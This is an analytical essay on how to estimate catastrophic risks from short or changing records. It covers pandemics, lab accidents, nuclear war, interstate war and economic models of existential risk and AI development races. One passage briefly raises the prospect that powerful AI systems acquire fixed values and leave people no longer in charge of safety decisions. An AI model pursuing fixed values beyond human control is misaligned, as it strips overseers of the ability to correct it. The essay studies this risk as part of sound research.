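Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed or fat-tailed. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 major epidemics from the past 2,500 years and found a tail so heavy that the mathematical average is infinite. If the chance of more than x deaths falls as x^(−α), with α below 1, and no epidemic can kill more than M people, the average grows roughly as M^(1−α). Raising M tenfold about doubles the average when α = 0.71 and more than quadruples it when α = 0.34. The average therefore depends heavily on the analyst's assumed worst case, which nobody has observed.

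The true average is finite because an epidemic can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb use this limit to estimate a large but finite average, and they advise planners to study the extremes rather than rely on expected averages. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) questions whether the data require a power law. A log-normal curve, which has a finite average, fits the 72 epidemics about as well. That curve's average is still several hundred times its median, so the practical difference is smaller than it seems. The two curves differ most for the largest epidemics, which are more likely under the power law.

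Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that epidemics can have very different death tolls even if their growth rates are fairly similar. Suppose an epidemic has killed e^(rt) people after time t, and the growth rate r has an exponential distribution with parameter λ, so that very high rates are rare. The chance of more than x deaths is then the chance that r exceeds ln(x)/t, which is x^(−λ/t). This is a power law, and its tail gets heavier the longer the epidemic grows unchecked. Early action can therefore change the odds of a giant epidemic far more than it changes the number of outbreaks.

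*When models and reality clash* (2024), by REPPARE, a University of Leeds project that reviews pandemic policy, criticises an earlier version of the World Bank estimates because events larger than any in modern history drive the average. That is true, but it's a weak objection to a heavy-tailed estimate. In the simulations, a respiratory pandemic with 100 million deaths has a 0.6% chance each year, so the chance of a century without one is about 55%. REPPARE's better argument is that medicine has changed since 1918.

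### Spillover, travel and medicine

Nearly all modern pandemics began with spillover, the passage of a pathogen from animals to people. Madhav and colleagues cite evidence that spillover epidemics are becoming more frequent and more severe as people clear forests, hunt and keep livestock more intensively. Marani and colleagues think new diseases could emerge three times as often in the coming decades, which would cut the return time of a 1918-like epidemic from 400 years to 127.

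In *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, Bell, von Agris and colleagues (2025) traced claims of rising outbreak risk back through their citations and found many poorly supported. One database cited as evidence of an "unprecedented" rise shows outbreaks peaking in the 1980s. Some papers treat the discovery of a virus as its arrival, so better testing looks like more disease. In the first known Nipah outbreak, in Malaysia, the infected bats had probably come a long way to feed at a pig farm planted with mangoes, rather than because of local deforestation. REPPARE, which shares a member with Bell and colleagues, adds that one widely cited exponential rise in deaths disappears when two Ebola outbreaks are excluded.

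Better detection has clearly inflated the apparent rise, but the real rate may also have changed. One of the studies that Bell and colleagues review found an association between Ebola outbreaks and forest loss in the two years before them.

Travel can spread a disease quickly, but it can also make populations less vulnerable. In 2003, one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others with SARS. Six of them flew on to five countries, and within days there were outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. But because of frequent travel, few populations are still as isolated as those of the Americas were when Europeans brought smallpox and measles. Freethink's *Air travel could be stopping the next plague* reports on an Oxford model in which mild strains spread between groups and leave people more resistant to deadlier ones. This helps only if a milder relative of the deadly strain has already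 circulated.

The argument that natural pandemic risk has fallen rests mostly on better medicine. According to REPPARE, most deaths in 1918 probably came from secondary bacterial infections, which doctors can now treat with antibiotics, so a repeat is "very unlikely". Epidemic deaths as a share of world population have also trended downward since 1500, according to *Are the high numbers of deaths in the 1500s old world diseases*, though that trend depends partly on assuming that people greatly underreported deaths in the 1500s. But COVID-19 killed millions of people who had access to antibiotics, which don't work against viruses.

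Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, objects to the use of the historical record to show that the very worst natural pandemics are rare. Manheim argues that the record is biased and the risk is non-stationary. A disease that wiped out an isolated population in prehistory might have left no trace, whereas the same pathogen could now reach every continent. Factory farms also give pathogens a route into humans that didn't exist for most of our species' history. The long zero-event record therefore covers a period when a global pandemic was hardly possible. (Baum makes the same point about natural hazards in general.)

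Manheim mainly claims that the probability is more uncertain than earlier work suggested. It could be much higher, but Manheim doesn't show that it is. I would separate pandemics by size, because improvements in medicine are good evidence that a given strain of influenza would kill a smaller share of people today, but much weaker evidence about a pathogen unlike any that doctors have treated.

Forecasts of a great pandemic can be much lower than the historical record implies. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports forecasts from a tournament of subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a good record on short-term questions. The median superforecaster gave a 3.6% chance that a non-engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median expert gave 8.1%. Madhav and colleagues estimate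 the chance of a pandemic of that size at 0.8% a year, or about 47% by 2100. Marani and colleagues' lower estimate of 0.25% a year, for a 1918-like epidemic, still comes to about 18%. Either the forecasters think that modern conditions have cut the risk several-fold, or they gave the historical record too little weight.

### Laboratory accidents

All these frequencies are meant to describe natural spillover. Madhav and colleagues exclude accidental and deliberate releases because modelling them would require details of laboratory practice and of terrorists' capabilities and strategies. They count COVID-19 as natural, but its origin is disputed. If it came from a laboratory, it belongs in a different reference class, and the natural rate of severe coronavirus pandemics is lower than they estimate.

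Laboratory staff are accidentally infected often enough to estimate the rate. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started from four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years of work in American high-containment laboratories, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. They multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that a worker infected with a highly transmissible influenza virus would start a widespread outbreak, and got a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year.

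If N similar laboratories work independently and each has a yearly chance p of starting a pandemic, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about Np when p is small. At 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory, ten laboratories would give 0.1% to 1% a year. Opening ten more would double the risk, and a rule that halved infections would halve it. Even if the rate per laboratory stayed steady for years, the total would change whenever someone funded or closed a programme.

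Even the rate per laboratory is in dispute. Fouchier (2015), a virologist who works on these viruses, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that historical data do not reflect the precautions at the laboratories that do this research. Fouchier's estimate is at most 3 in a trillion per laboratory-year, more than 30 million times lower than the estimate from historical data. Nobody could get a figure that low by counting accidents, since it would take hundreds of billions of laboratory-years to see one. The figure depends on how well the safeguards work and whether several might fail together. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference class, which could be high-containment laboratories in general or only those with the extra precautions.

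*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses a separate assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance that an accident in this kind of US research causes a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. If a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, and laboratories elsewhere are as safe as American ones, the worldwide chance is four times as high, or 0.008% to 0.4%. Accidents would add very little risk at the bottom of that range, while at the top they would be about as likely to cause a pandemic as nature is to produce another pandemic like that of 1918, though not necessarily one as deadly.

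### Deliberate release

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* then doubles the risk again to include deliberate misuse, because Gryphon Scientific judged the risk of misuse to be about as serious as the risk of accidents. That judgement is about present dangers and can't be a historical frequency, because there is no known case of anyone deliberately starting a pandemic.

The absence of a deliberate pandemic can mean that nobody wanted to cause one, that those who wanted to were unable, or that someone stopped them. States have run large biological weapons programmes, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons before it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, so some people have wanted to use such weapons. Clancy cites research finding that the main obstacle to bioweapons has been the difficulty of the laboratory work, which advances in biology and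 AI may reduce.

Suppose that 20 groups in a century want to cause a pandemic and none is able to. The record shows no attacks. If one group in ten then becomes able, the expected number rises to two per century, unless someone stops them. An analyst who relied on the old record would see no change until the first attack. The error can also go the other way, because better screening, policing or vaccines could lower the risk without leaving any trace in a record that was already empty. (Attackers may also adapt to whatever defences they meet.)

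### Where a base rate is enough

For natural pandemics up to about the severity of 1918, a base rate is a sound starting point if it uses the frequency of recent decades and accounts separately for medicine. For larger pandemics, it soon becomes unreliable. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports a 2008 survey of participants at a conference on catastrophic risk. Their median estimates were 5% for a natural pandemic that kills more than a billion people before 2100 and 0.05% for one that causes human extinction. No epidemic record can support the hundredfold difference between these estimates.

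For laboratory accidents, a base rate can give the number of infections per laboratory-year, but the number of laboratories, their rules and the chance of wider spread have to come from current information. The absence of past pandemics from deliberate release mostly reflects what earlier attackers were able to do, so an estimate of that risk has to start with who could cause a pandemic now and who would want to.

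## What can a short and changing record say about human-made risks?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no AI system has yet caused an existential catastrophe. These are zero-event records, like our species' long survival, but they are far shorter. The nuclear record covers 81 years, and chatbots have been in wide use for only four. People have also changed these technologies a great deal in that time, so the danger today may be very different from the average over the record.

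### Eighty-one quiet years

Several methods turn n years without an event into a yearly chance. For the 81 years without a nuclear war, the rule of thumb 1/(3n) gives 1/243, or 0.4%. Laplace's rule, 1/(n + 2), gives 1/83, or 1.2%. It starts by treating every yearly probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then gives less weight to those that make n quiet years unlikely. The one-in-ten likelihood bound, which gave the ceiling on natural extinction risk, is 2.3/81, or 2.8%. At that rate, 81 years without a nuclear war would have had a one-in-ten chance.

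| Record | 1/(3n) | Laplace's rule | One-in-ten ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years without extinction | 1 in 600,000 per year | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 81 years without nuclear war | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| 4 years of widely used chatbots | 8% | 17% | a rate of 0.58 |

The chance of a nuclear war in the next century is 34% at a constant 0.4% a year and 94% at a constant 2.8%. Both rates are based on the same 81 years of evidence, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of rule.

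A record of 81 quiet years is weak evidence about the annual risk. Such a record would have a probability of 44% if the true chance were 1% a year, and 92% if it were 0.1%. It therefore only about doubles the odds of the lower rate relative to the higher one. Someone who started out ten to one in favour of either rate should still favour it.

Even the count of zero nuclear wars is debatable. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, and if that counts as a nuclear war, there has been one in 82 years. Laplace's rule then gives 2/84, or 2.4% a year. But only the United States had the bomb in 1945, so nobody could retaliate with one, and the case tells us little about war between nuclear powers. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines the historical record with the views of experts and forecasters. It estimates the chance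 of nuclear war at about 1.1% a year, and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38%.

For chatbots, the one-in-ten ceiling is a rate of 0.58 catastrophes a year, or a 44% chance of at least one in any given year. Hardly anyone believes the danger has been that high, so the ceiling rules out very few of the views people hold. Four years without a catastrophe have a probability of 96% if the risk is 1% a year and 66% if it is 10%, so the record barely helps us choose between those two estimates.

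With so little data, the estimate depends almost entirely on the starting assumption. On the day a new technology appears, Laplace's rule gives it a 1 in 2 chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If we count in months instead of years, the same rule gives a 12 in 13 chance over that year. For the nuclear record, switching to months changes the estimate only from 1.20% to 1.22%.

### Kennedy's odds

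The cryptographer Hellman, who writes on nuclear risk, reports that President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 "somewhere between one in three and even". A probability p corresponds to a hazard of −ln(1 − p), so Kennedy's odds correspond to a hazard of 0.41 to 0.69, or 0.5% to 0.9% a year when spread over 81 years. If Kennedy was right, and if the war would have been nuclear, a crisis of less than two weeks contributed more risk than the 1/(3n) rule gives for the entire period.

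Kennedy was estimating the chance of war, and a war over Cuba might have stayed conventional. He was also one of the two leaders whose decisions would settle the outcome, so his odds were partly a guess about what he would do.

Still, near misses are evidence that a count of disasters leaves out. Hellman compares each year to the toss of a weighted coin, with heads standing for nuclear war. A long run of tails gives only limited evidence about the weighting. An observer who watched each toss would learn more, because a coin that drops flat every time is probably weighted heavily towards tails, while one that teeters on its edge before falling probably isn't.

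Near misses can also be reassuring. Suppose nuclear wars grow out of crises, so the yearly rate is the number of crises per year times the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear war. If historians discover ten forgotten crises, they have to raise their estimate of how often crises happen, but lower their estimate of how often a crisis leads to nuclear war, because none of the ten did. Whether the overall estimate rises depends on how close each crisis came to nuclear war, which is a judgement about what particular people would have done.

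### When the rate changes

All the figures so far assume a constant rate. If the rate varies, the chance of getting through a period is e^(−H), where H, the accumulated hazard, is the sum of the yearly rates. The upper bound from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then applies only to the average rate over the record, not to the rate in any one year.

For 200,000 years of survival, the one-in-ten bound allows the total hazard, H, to be as high as 2.3. Spread evenly, that is the familiar 1 in 87,000 per year. But the chance of surviving to the present would also be one in ten if the risk had been zero for 199,900 years and then 2.3% a year for the last hundred. If all of the hazard fell in the 81 years since 1945, it would be 2.8% a year. That is the same ceiling the nuclear record gives by itself, so the earlier 199,919 years do not tighten the bound on a danger that began in 1945.

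Even the 81-year record gives very different ceilings on today's rate, depending on how we suppose the rate has moved.

| Assumed path of the rate since 1945 | One-in-ten ceiling on today's rate |
|---|---|
| Constant | 2.8% a year |
| Rising in a straight line from zero | 5.7% |
| Doubling every ten years | 16% |
| Halving every ten years | 0.06% |

The ceilings for doubling and halving differ by a factor of more than 270, yet both are equally consistent with the absence of nuclear war since 1945. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the record, and that evidence is mixed. More countries have nuclear weapons now than in 1962, but the United States and Russia have far fewer warheads than at the height of the Cold War.

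### State risk and step risk

Some dangers don't have a yearly rate. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. The risk of nuclear war, for example, builds up while countries keep nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from making a transition, and it is the same however long the transition takes. McAleese treats the creation of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people in practically every field, as a step risk.

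The distinction matters most for decisions about timing. If developers delay superintelligent AI by a year, everyone faces the state risks it might have removed for another year, but researchers also get another year to make the transition safer. McAleese guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers this by one percentage point. For natural state risks, McAleese uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year. On these numbers, a year's delay reduces the risk from AI by 10,000 times as much as it adds in natural risk.

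A delay also means waiting through human-made risks, which are harder to account for than natural ones. McAleese says that delay makes things worse if the other risks exceed about 1% a year, but on McAleese's own assumptions, the threshold is closer to 2%. Without a delay, the chance of coming through is 50%. A year's delay raises the chance that the transition goes well to 51%. If there is a 1% chance of some other catastrophe in that year, the overall chance is 0.99 × 0.51, or 50.5%, so the delay still helps. The break-even risk is 1 in 51, because another catastrophe changes the outcome only when the transition would have gone well, which is about half the time.

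Nuclear war alone would be unlikely to reach that. Even if the annual chance of nuclear war were at its ceiling of 2.8%, more than two-thirds of nuclear wars would have to be existential catastrophes.

The weak point is the guess that a year of research lowers the step risk by a full percentage point. If the reduction is a hundredth of a point, the break-even risk falls to 0.02% a year. McAleese also considers ways waiting could make the transition more dangerous, such as a "hardware overhang", in which computing power builds up during the delay and lets the first very capable system advance abruptly.

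Years without a catastrophe can set an upper limit on a state risk, because the catastrophe could have happened in any of them, but they can't limit the risk of a step nobody has taken. The transition to advanced AI may be many small steps, with each new system a separate trial. In that case, N releases without a catastrophe would suggest a risk of at most about 2.3/N per release, since a higher risk would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of producing that record. This limit applies to the next system only if it is as safe as the earlier ones, but developers release new systems because they can do things the old ones couldn't.

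### Has the rate of war changed?

War is a good test of whether people could detect a change in the rate of a human-made danger, because its record is long and contains many events.

In the mid-20th century, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that wars between states begin at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a power law. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both ideas on the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War, a standard dataset. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars were consistent with a constant rate. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the sizes fitted a power law so heavy-tailed that a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare.

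Clauset tested whether the "long peace" since the Second World War marks a real change. He defined a large war as one in the deadliest quarter of the 95 wars on record, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 of these from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could explain the drop, Clauset repeatedly simulated the history, keeping the date of every war but drawing its size at random from the historical list. Of the simulated histories, 62% contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and 11% contained a cluster as violent as 1914 to 1939.

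The 62% is the chance of such a lull *somewhere* in the record. Looking at those 64 years in particular is a fairer test of the long peace, since the end of the Second World War is a natural place to look for a change. There were 24 large wars in 181 years, so a constant rate predicts about 8.5 of them between 1940 and 2003. The chance of five or fewer is then about 15%, which is lower than 62% but still well above the usual threshold for ruling out luck.

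Clauset extended the simulations into the future and found that the long peace would have to last about another hundred years before it stood out clearly from chance. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. The rate of large wars may have halved after 1939, which would be a major historical change, and statisticians could not be sure of it until around the end of this century. Clauset acknowledges that the test can't exclude a real change and concludes only that any change was not dramatic.

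Other statisticians do find changes. In *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) used a method that splits a series wherever this explains the data better, with a penalty for each split so that it doesn't react to every small fluctuation. They adapted it for heavy-tailed data and found breaks in the early to mid-19th century, on either side of the World Wars, and near the end of the Cold War. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, looked for a single break and found that 1950 was the most likely date. Hjort says in the University of Oslo magazine Apollon that it could also have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists proposed dates ranging from the 1830s to 1994.

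These findings conflict less than they seem to. The critics mostly studied how deadly wars are, whereas Clauset's steadiest result is how often wars begin. A break around 1950 also doesn't have to mean a lasting decline. Subtracting the ten large wars of 1914 to 1939 from Clauset's count leaves nine in the 91 years before 1914, or about one every ten years. That is close to the post-war rate of one every 12.8 years, so the period of the World Wars may be the exception.

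Some of the dispute is about what to measure. Dividing battle deaths by world population shows how dangerous war is for an average person, and it nearly always produces a decline because the population has grown so much. Clauset uses absolute numbers instead, arguing that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. Fagan and colleagues ran their analysis both ways and found breaks in both. They also describe how rough the data are. Estimates of deaths in China's Taiping rebellion run from 10 million to 70 million, while the Correlates of War lists about 111,000 battle deaths, all from the later phase of the conflict.

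### Is stationarity dead?

Hydrologists have had a similar argument about floods, with one important difference. They have a physical reason to expect change.

Engineers have traditionally designed dams, bridges and drains on the assumption that floods vary within fixed limits that can be learned from past records. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued that climate change had made this assumption invalid. If a storm that overwhelms a drain has a steady 1% chance each year, the chance of at least one such storm in 50 years is 39%. That rises to 64% if the yearly chance climbs evenly from 1% to 3% over the same period.

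Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) replied in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* that stationarity is a property of models, not of rivers. Nature always changes, and a stationary model can include a lot of change if that change is random. They would call a process non-stationary only if someone can predict the change as a definite function of time. Where people understand a past change, such as the growth of a town over a river's catchment, they recommend adjusting the old records to present conditions and then using a stationary model for the future. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) had warned in *Modeling and mitigating natural hazards* that using a non-stationary model unnecessarily can make predictions worse, because each added trend has to be estimated from the same limited data.

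Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'*, describe a river's flow as a + bz, where z is random variation whose pattern stays the same, and a and b change over time as people alter the climate. They agree that it is extremely hard to prove a trend from flood records alone, because wet and dry years cluster, and a process with no trend can drift for decades as though it had one. They therefore worry about missing a real trend. They argue that engineers shouldn't wait for proof from the data before allowing for changes in rainfall, because basic physics implies that a warmer atmosphere will cause them. They also point out that their critics suggest allowing for extra uncertainty about the future, which already amounts to assuming that the future will differ from the past.

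Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of a word. On the practical question, Milly and his co-authors have the better case when there is good independent evidence of a trend. Without that evidence, any trend would be a guess, and their critics have the better case.

Trends are easier to detect in sea levels than in wars because each tide gauge provides a new measurement every year. *Fusing Sparse Observations and Dense Simulations for Spatial Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) tested for trends in the highest water level of each year at 29 tide gauges on the US East and Gulf coasts. At 19 of them, it had risen significantly, and the median rise was 4.6 mm a year. In computer simulations that left out long-term sea level rise, only 1 site in 100 had a significant trend. The rise was detectable even though it totalled just 0.2 metres over the 43-year record, compared with 1 to 4 metres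 for a once-in-a-century flood. Large wars provide a new data point only about every eight years, and nuclear wars have provided none since 1945.

Even when the science supports a trend, it can be hard to put into official figures. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, designed its new rainfall atlas to drop the old one's assumption that rainfall statistics stay constant over time. It planned one volume on present-day rainfall and another with projections to 2100. In 2025 the Daily Herald reported that work on the projections had been on hold for months, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review. In a presentation on the atlas, Smith (2025) said the full release would be a single volume that included trends but gave estimates only for the present day.

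Changes in risk are harder to estimate for nuclear war and advanced AI than for floods. There are good reasons to think the rates have changed, but there is no equivalent of thermodynamics to show by how much or, in some cases, in which direction. To adjust the nuclear record to present conditions, as Koutsoyiannis and Montanari advise for rivers, we would have to know how much the risk changes when another country gets the bomb or when two governments set up a hotline.

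### Many separate decisions, or a few linked ones

The best objection to this scepticism is that many human-caused events happen at steady rates, which we would not expect if human choice made base rates useless. Every road death involves somebody's decision to drive, to speed or to look at a phone, yet the number of deaths in a large country usually changes by only a few per cent a year. Interstate wars also result from human decisions, and they have begun at much the same rate for nearly two centuries.

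Road deaths vary little by chance from year to year because good and bad luck average out across many drivers. Suppose a country expects 40,000 deaths a year, from millions of drivers who each have a tiny, independent chance of a fatal crash. The typical random variation in the total is the square root of 40,000, which is 200, or half a per cent.

Averaging reduces only the variation that is independent across drivers. If a shared change, such as a recession or a new speed limit, shifts total deaths by 5%, that is 2,000 deaths, or ten times the random variation, and having more drivers wouldn't reduce that percentage. The steadiness of road deaths therefore depends on shared conditions staying much the same. Governments can change those conditions on purpose, so the rate can be endogenous even if it has been stationary for years.

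When an outcome depends on two leaders in a crisis, one decision can change the whole result, so there is nothing to average over. The decisions are also linked, because each leader is trying to guess what the other will do. Estimating a base rate would require a long series of similar crises with similar leaders, which nobody has.

Wars are harder to explain, because only a few people decide whether to start each one. Clauset calls the steady rate of wars "a profound mystery", given how much the number of states, their weapons and their trade have changed since 1823. Opposing trends may have cancelled out, since Europe became more peaceful after 1945 while wars became more common in parts of Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia. In a University of Colorado Boulder (2018) article, Clauset suggests that the international system is so widely spread that it dampens the long-run effect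 of any one leader or alliance.

Pooling many disputes would help produce the same effect. When many rare and mostly unrelated processes run side by side, their combined events tend to look random in time with a steady rate, even if each process is quite irregular. A great many disputes exist between states, and any of them can lead to war. The combined rate can stay steady while the danger in a particular dispute rises or falls enormously, so a rate of one new war every 1.91 years is of very little help in predicting whether the United States and Russia will fight next year.

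The objection is right that human involvement doesn't rule out a base rate, but it matters more how many decisions go into the count and whether they share a cause. A steady rate of ordinary wars is therefore poor evidence about nuclear war, which could come from a single crisis. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, but the only two wars on or near that scale began before anyone had nuclear weapons. Those weapons could make such a war less likely, because leaders fear it, and far deadlier if it happens.

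AI can cause both scattered errors and failures that affect many people at once. If millions of people each get an occasional wrong answer from a chatbot, the total number of errors may be as steady as road deaths. But most of those people use the same few models, so their conversations are less independent than they look. An update that introduces a flaw into one model can affect all of its users on the same day.

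## What sets the odds when developers, rivals and attackers are choosing?

When a danger depends on a few people's decisions, there is no long series of events to count. Economists have tried to work out the odds by modelling what the decision-makers want and how each option would change the risk. The simplest models have one decision-maker, and the harder ones add rivals who want to be first or attackers who study the defences.

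### One decision-maker

The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a fixed 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, regardless of what people do. It discounted future benefits by that amount because nobody might be left to enjoy them. At that rate, the chance of extinction is about 10% per century, and the chance of lasting another 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000.

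*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from the same 0.1% for today but lets a planner, who represents a whole society acting as one, change it. At each moment the planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for disease surveillance. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. In the paper's worked example, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, and giving up half of consumption cuts it to a quarter.

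At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor enough to value extra consumption more than a small reduction in risk. The hazard rises with technology, by 2% a year in the example. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner eventually starts giving up some consumption for safety. That happens about 25 years from now, when the hazard is a little under 0.2% a year. The hazard then declines, by about 0.4% a year in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a pattern economists have proposed for inequality and pollution.

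In the example, the accumulated hazard from now on, X, is about 0.43, which gives a 65% chance of never having a human-made existential catastrophe. If the hazard stayed at 0.1% forever, X would be infinite and the chance would be zero. Both calculations use the same hazard for this year, so even a perfect estimate of it would barely narrow the range of possible long-run odds.

The 65% depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a parameter called γ, which is 1.5 in the example. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard never falls fast enough and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several studies that support values above 1. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* adds that the share of spending on health has risen dramatically, as this kind of model predicts. But that is only weak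 evidence about existential risk, because health care mostly benefits the people who receive it, while most of those who would benefit from preventing extinction haven't been born.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model tied the danger to consumption, when technology seems the likelier source of the worst risks, according to *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper. In the 2024 version the hazard depends directly on the level of technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers the objection. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises a different problem, that people may not stay in charge of the decision. If powerful AI systems acquire fixed values before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk, people may never pay for safety, however rich the world becomes.

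### Does speed help?

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth makes a catastrophe less likely, because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology and can afford safety sooner. A sudden ten-year leap forward today would raise the chance of long-run survival from 65% to 65.7%.

This holds only if all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which they don't. Suppose technology raises the danger in proportion to A, while safety measures improve on their own timetable and divide the danger by (1 + t)² after t years. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total risk X is 2, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or 14%. If people speed up technology so that A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. Many worries about AI have this form, because people fear that its capabilities will improve faster than the methods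 for controlling them.

Speed can also be dangerous if the risk comes from making new technologies (step risk) and not just from having them (state risk). Suppose N risky experiments lie ahead and society runs v of them a year, so they take N/v years. If each experiment is equally risky at any pace, the total risk doesn't depend on speed. But if running experiments closer together makes each one more dangerous, so that the yearly risk is c × v², the total over N/v years is cNv, which rises with speed. A constant state risk of s per year while the experiments last adds sN/v, and the sum is smallest when v is the square root of s/c.

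That speed is finite, but it is above zero whenever there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reach the same conclusion for growth in general in the abstract of the paper's newest version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). They write that the growth rate with the least risk is usually positive and "may easily be high". Whether the world is now growing faster or slower than that depends on quantities like s and c, which nobody has measured.

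### Deciding when to stop

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) gives the planner a simpler choice of how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance δ of ending the human race. Another year is worth the risk as long as δ × v is below 10%, where v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today, where a year of life is valued at around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000 per person. Because v rises as people get richer, the planner eventually stops.

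| Yearly danger (δ) | γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 2% | 1 or 2 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

With a yearly danger of 1%, the planner runs the AI until v reaches 10. With a yearly danger of 2%, the limit is 5, and v is already 6, so the planner never turns the AI on. Doubling the yearly danger therefore cuts the total risk from 33% (or 4%) to zero, and ranking the two AIs by yearly danger would put their total risks in the wrong order.

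Jones describes the 1% and 2% as "completely made up", so the 33% isn't a forecast. The planner is more cautious at higher values of γ, but may still accept a much larger risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

All these results assume that someone can weigh the total benefit against the total danger and act on it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough, and competition between developers is an obvious way policy could fail that badly.

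### Three labs and a prize

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) introduced the model that most later work on AI races builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. In the model, adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, information can also increase it, because teams that know they are nearly level also know how much they could gain by being slightly less careful.

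In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how large such effects might be. The model covers a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

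When the labs in this model delay, they spend more months with dangerous systems, but they also learn more about safety before they build the most capable ones. Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. Under that assumption, delay is usually worthwhile. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only lengthen their exposure.

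If all three labs decide together, the only cost to them of arriving a month later is that their profits also come a month later, which Gan puts at 0.25%. They therefore keep slowing down until another month would reduce the total hazard by only 0.25%.

If a lab decides alone to slow by a month while the others carry on, the hazard falls by only V/3. The lab loses the same 0.25% from waiting, and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the commercial prize for leading the market. So it slows only if V/3 is more than 2.75%, which means that V must exceed 8.25%, 33 times the threshold for labs that decide together. The threshold is higher partly because the lab ignores the danger that its speed creates for its two rivals, and partly because it hopes to take the prize from them.

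| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that three racing labs would choose that speed. The model calculates how much the labs would slow down under other arrangements if those starting figures were right, but it provides no evidence that they are.

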